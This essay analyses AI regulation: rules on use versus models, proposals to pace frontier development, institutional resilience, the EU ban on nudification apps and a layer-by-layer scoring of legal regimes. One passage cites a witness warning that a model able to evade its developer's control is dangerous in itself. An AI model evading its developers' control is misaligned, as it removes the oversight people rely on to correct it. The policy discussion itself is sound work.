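John deVadoss argued in IEEE Spectrum in 2026 that governments should regulate the uses of AI and not the models. One premise is that a general-purpose model is neither safe nor dangerous in itself. The ability to find flaws in a hospital's software can help the hospital fix them or help a criminal exploit them. Another premise is that rules on development slow down people who have done no harm. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, summarise the argument as a defence of developers' freedom to experiment without burdensome licences and technical standards.

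Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, argues in *Regulate AI Use Not AI Development* that past laws regulated browsers and websites, not the technical protocols beneath them. It also argues that rules on building models would favour large companies over small ones, which is plausible because a large company can spread the cost of compliance over more customers. But the historical claim has exceptions, such as the 1994 American statute on wiretapping, which regulated infrastructure.

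Critics reply that some dangers do not depend on any particular use. A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that regulating a general-purpose model one application at a time is a "losing game of whac-a-mole". The witness said the most extreme risks come from the model itself. A model that could evade its developer's control would be dangerous before anyone used it for a forbidden purpose. The witness still wanted rules on applications to address other risks.

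A new rule on use would also add little against malicious code when the police cannot find the attacker, because breaking into other people's computers is already a crime in most countries. It would have more effect on a lender or employer that uses AI openly and can be found.

### Assessing and pacing the frontier

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wants rules for the developers of the most capable models. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) argued that developers should improve models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), rests on the premise that the size of the risk depends on how developers build and test a model and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want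 authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

The newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026) describes the proposed law, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use one internally. The government or licensed testers could block a release or a training run. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, much as supervisors do at banks. The law would also block models whose capabilities had outgrown their safeguards.

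The newest idea is a waiting period, which Amodei suggests should last 60 to 90 days, before a much stronger model can help build its successor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Earlier in November, the evaluation group METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. The gap between 14 and 60 days suggests how hard it is for a company to wait while its rivals do not, and that difficulty is the best argument for a law.

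Critics doubt the motives behind the proposal. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for strict limits on the same day as Amodei. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026). *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had earlier objected that the company run by the September essay's author was winning the race it wanted to slow, and asked whether the industry should police itself at all. Part 2 partly answers Karpf by giving the government power to block models.

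Substitution by foreign models is a more serious objection, because it would apply even if everyone's motives were good. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A 90-day wait equals a quarter to a half of that lead, although the real loss would be smaller because researchers could keep working with older models. Once a foreign developer released a comparable model, the American rule would no longer limit access to the capability. Amodei proposes coordinating with China and tightening export controls, so his rule on models depends on restricting chips as well.

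Ball and Ramakrishnan would have laws cover large developers rather than particular models. This avoids arguments about which model crosses a threshold, and a developer could not escape the law by replacing extra training with longer reasoning. It would still miss a small group that adapts an open-weight model.

### Preparing institutions

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, keeping models from dangerous people cannot be the main defence. They also think people and organisations change more slowly than AI, so institutions will set the pace of its effects. They therefore want to reform institutions and make society more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defence.

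Resilience against malicious code would mean that hospitals fix software flaws quickly and keep backups that an attacker cannot reach. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) similarly recommends regulating the whole chain of events that leads to a harm and strengthening the existing obstacles along it. This approach does not depend on knowing which model an attacker used, so a new open-weight model would not make it obsolete.

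The slowness of organisations delays the benefits of AI more than it delays attacks. A hospital needs a budget, staff and approval before it can replace an old system, while a criminal can try a new model the day it appears. But organisations that redesign themselves fast can break controls they later find they needed. Neely (2026), in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, calls this objection fair but replies that the tools arrive anyway, so doing nothing is not neutral.

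How much time institutions have to adapt depends partly on whether AI can take over AI research. Kapoor and colleagues tested whether AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, could do open-ended research, and expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. METR's finding suggests faster progress, but the two results are compatible because AI can greatly speed up human researchers before it can replace them. If full automation came soon, institutions would have less time and Amodei's case for slowing down would be stronger.

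### The ban on nudification apps

Nudification apps turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. An EU ban on them has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission. Lawmakers added the ban to the AI Act by amendment, the National Law Review reported in July.

The ban targets deployment because it covers products based on their purpose. It does not restrict the photographs, the chips or most of the image models that such an app could use. Regulating each of the other targets instead would leave a different loophole.

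| Target | Whom a rule would bind | What someone could use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | People who publish or collect pictures | Pictures already online |
| Chips | Owners of large clusters | A home computer |
| Models | Developers of image models | A copy that someone has already downloaded |
| Apps (the EU's choice) | Companies that sell or run them | A site outside the EU, or an open model at home |
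| Sharing | The person who posts the fake | An anonymous account |

A determined offender can therefore get round the ban. But, as with any restricted tool, the ban's effect depends on how hard the easiest substitute is to use. Installing and adapting an image model takes more skill and time than tapping a button in an app, so the ban should stop some people who would act on impulse. Lawmakers also give up less by banning an app for undressing strangers, which has hardly any legitimate use, than by restricting cameras, almost all of which have one.

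General-purpose image tools are harder to regulate. A company could rename its app a photo editor and let users type the request themselves, which would evade the ban if regulators apply it only to apps that advertise the purpose. If they apply it to any tool capable of the result, makers of ordinary image software will have to build in refusals, and the ban will in effect begin to regulate models.

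Breaches are hard to trace as well. A victim may learn of a fake only when it circulates, and the picture may not show which app made it. App makers outside Europe may ignore fines, as Clearview has done. Regulators can more easily put pressure on the app stores, payment companies and web hosts that do business in Europe. Regulators have had only days to enforce the ban, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works.

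### Scoring laws by layer

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) scores six regimes, including the EU's AI Act, China's rules and NIST's voluntary risk framework, on their coverage of eight layers of an AI system: source data, document retrieval, the model, its output, memory, the agent, its actions and feedback. A regime got 0 if no provision covered a layer, 1 for indirect coverage or voluntary guidance, 2 for a general duty and 3 for a specific, enforceable duty aimed at that layer.

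Source data and models each averaged 2.3 across the six regimes. The first four layers averaged 1.9 and the last four 1.0. The agent layer averaged 0.3, and four regimes scored zero on it. An agent that writes malicious code and then uses it against a target would fall mostly under the layers that rules written for AI cover least.

The researchers say the scores are their own reading of the texts, and they give the basis for each one so that readers can change it and recalculate. Some scores need changing. NIST's framework got 3 for models and 3 for output, although the scale allows only 1 for voluntary guidance. Capping every NIST score at 1 would lower the average for the first four layers to below 1.7 and barely change the average for the last four. The gap between the two averages would narrow, but most of it would remain.

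The nudification ban could also change the EU's score for output, which is 2 because the Act requires labels on certain AI-made content. A ban on one kind of output is a more specific duty, so a reader could reasonably raise the score to 3, which would lift the average for output from 1.7 to 1.8.

The study has two larger limits. Its eight layers do not include hardware, so it leaves out American export controls on chips, which are probably the strictest rules on AI development anywhere. It also scores what laws require, not whether anyone obeys them, so the EU got a 3 for source data even though Clearview has not paid its fines.

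### Distance from the subject

Cameras and chips are both physical, but a local rule on chips does less to protect residents than a local rule on cameras. A camera has to be near its subject, so a city that takes down its plate readers stops them recording cars on its streets, and a court that collects smart glasses at the door protects the people inside. A city cannot protect its residents from malicious code by inspecting the computers within its borders, because the attacker's computer can be anywhere. American councils have passed most of the facial recognition bans and cancelled most of the plate reader contracts, but they have little power over AI that needs no sensors beyond their own use of it.

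Cameras also have to stay in place for surveillance to continue, so removing one ends its view of the street at once. Developers need a large cluster to train a model, but they can then copy it, and every copy outside the cluster would still work if a government shut the cluster down a year later. A rule on training chips therefore has to take effect before the capability exists, when its danger is still a forecast. San Diego's council, by contrast, could wait for a scandal and then have its cameras removed.

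The difference is smaller for services with many customers. A company that answers millions of requests a day needs many chips, and those chips sit in buildings that officials can visit. Regulators can require the company to refuse requests, keep records and close accounts. None of this applies to a person who has downloaded a capable model to a home computer, because that person needs no connection to the company that made it and no equipment near the victim.
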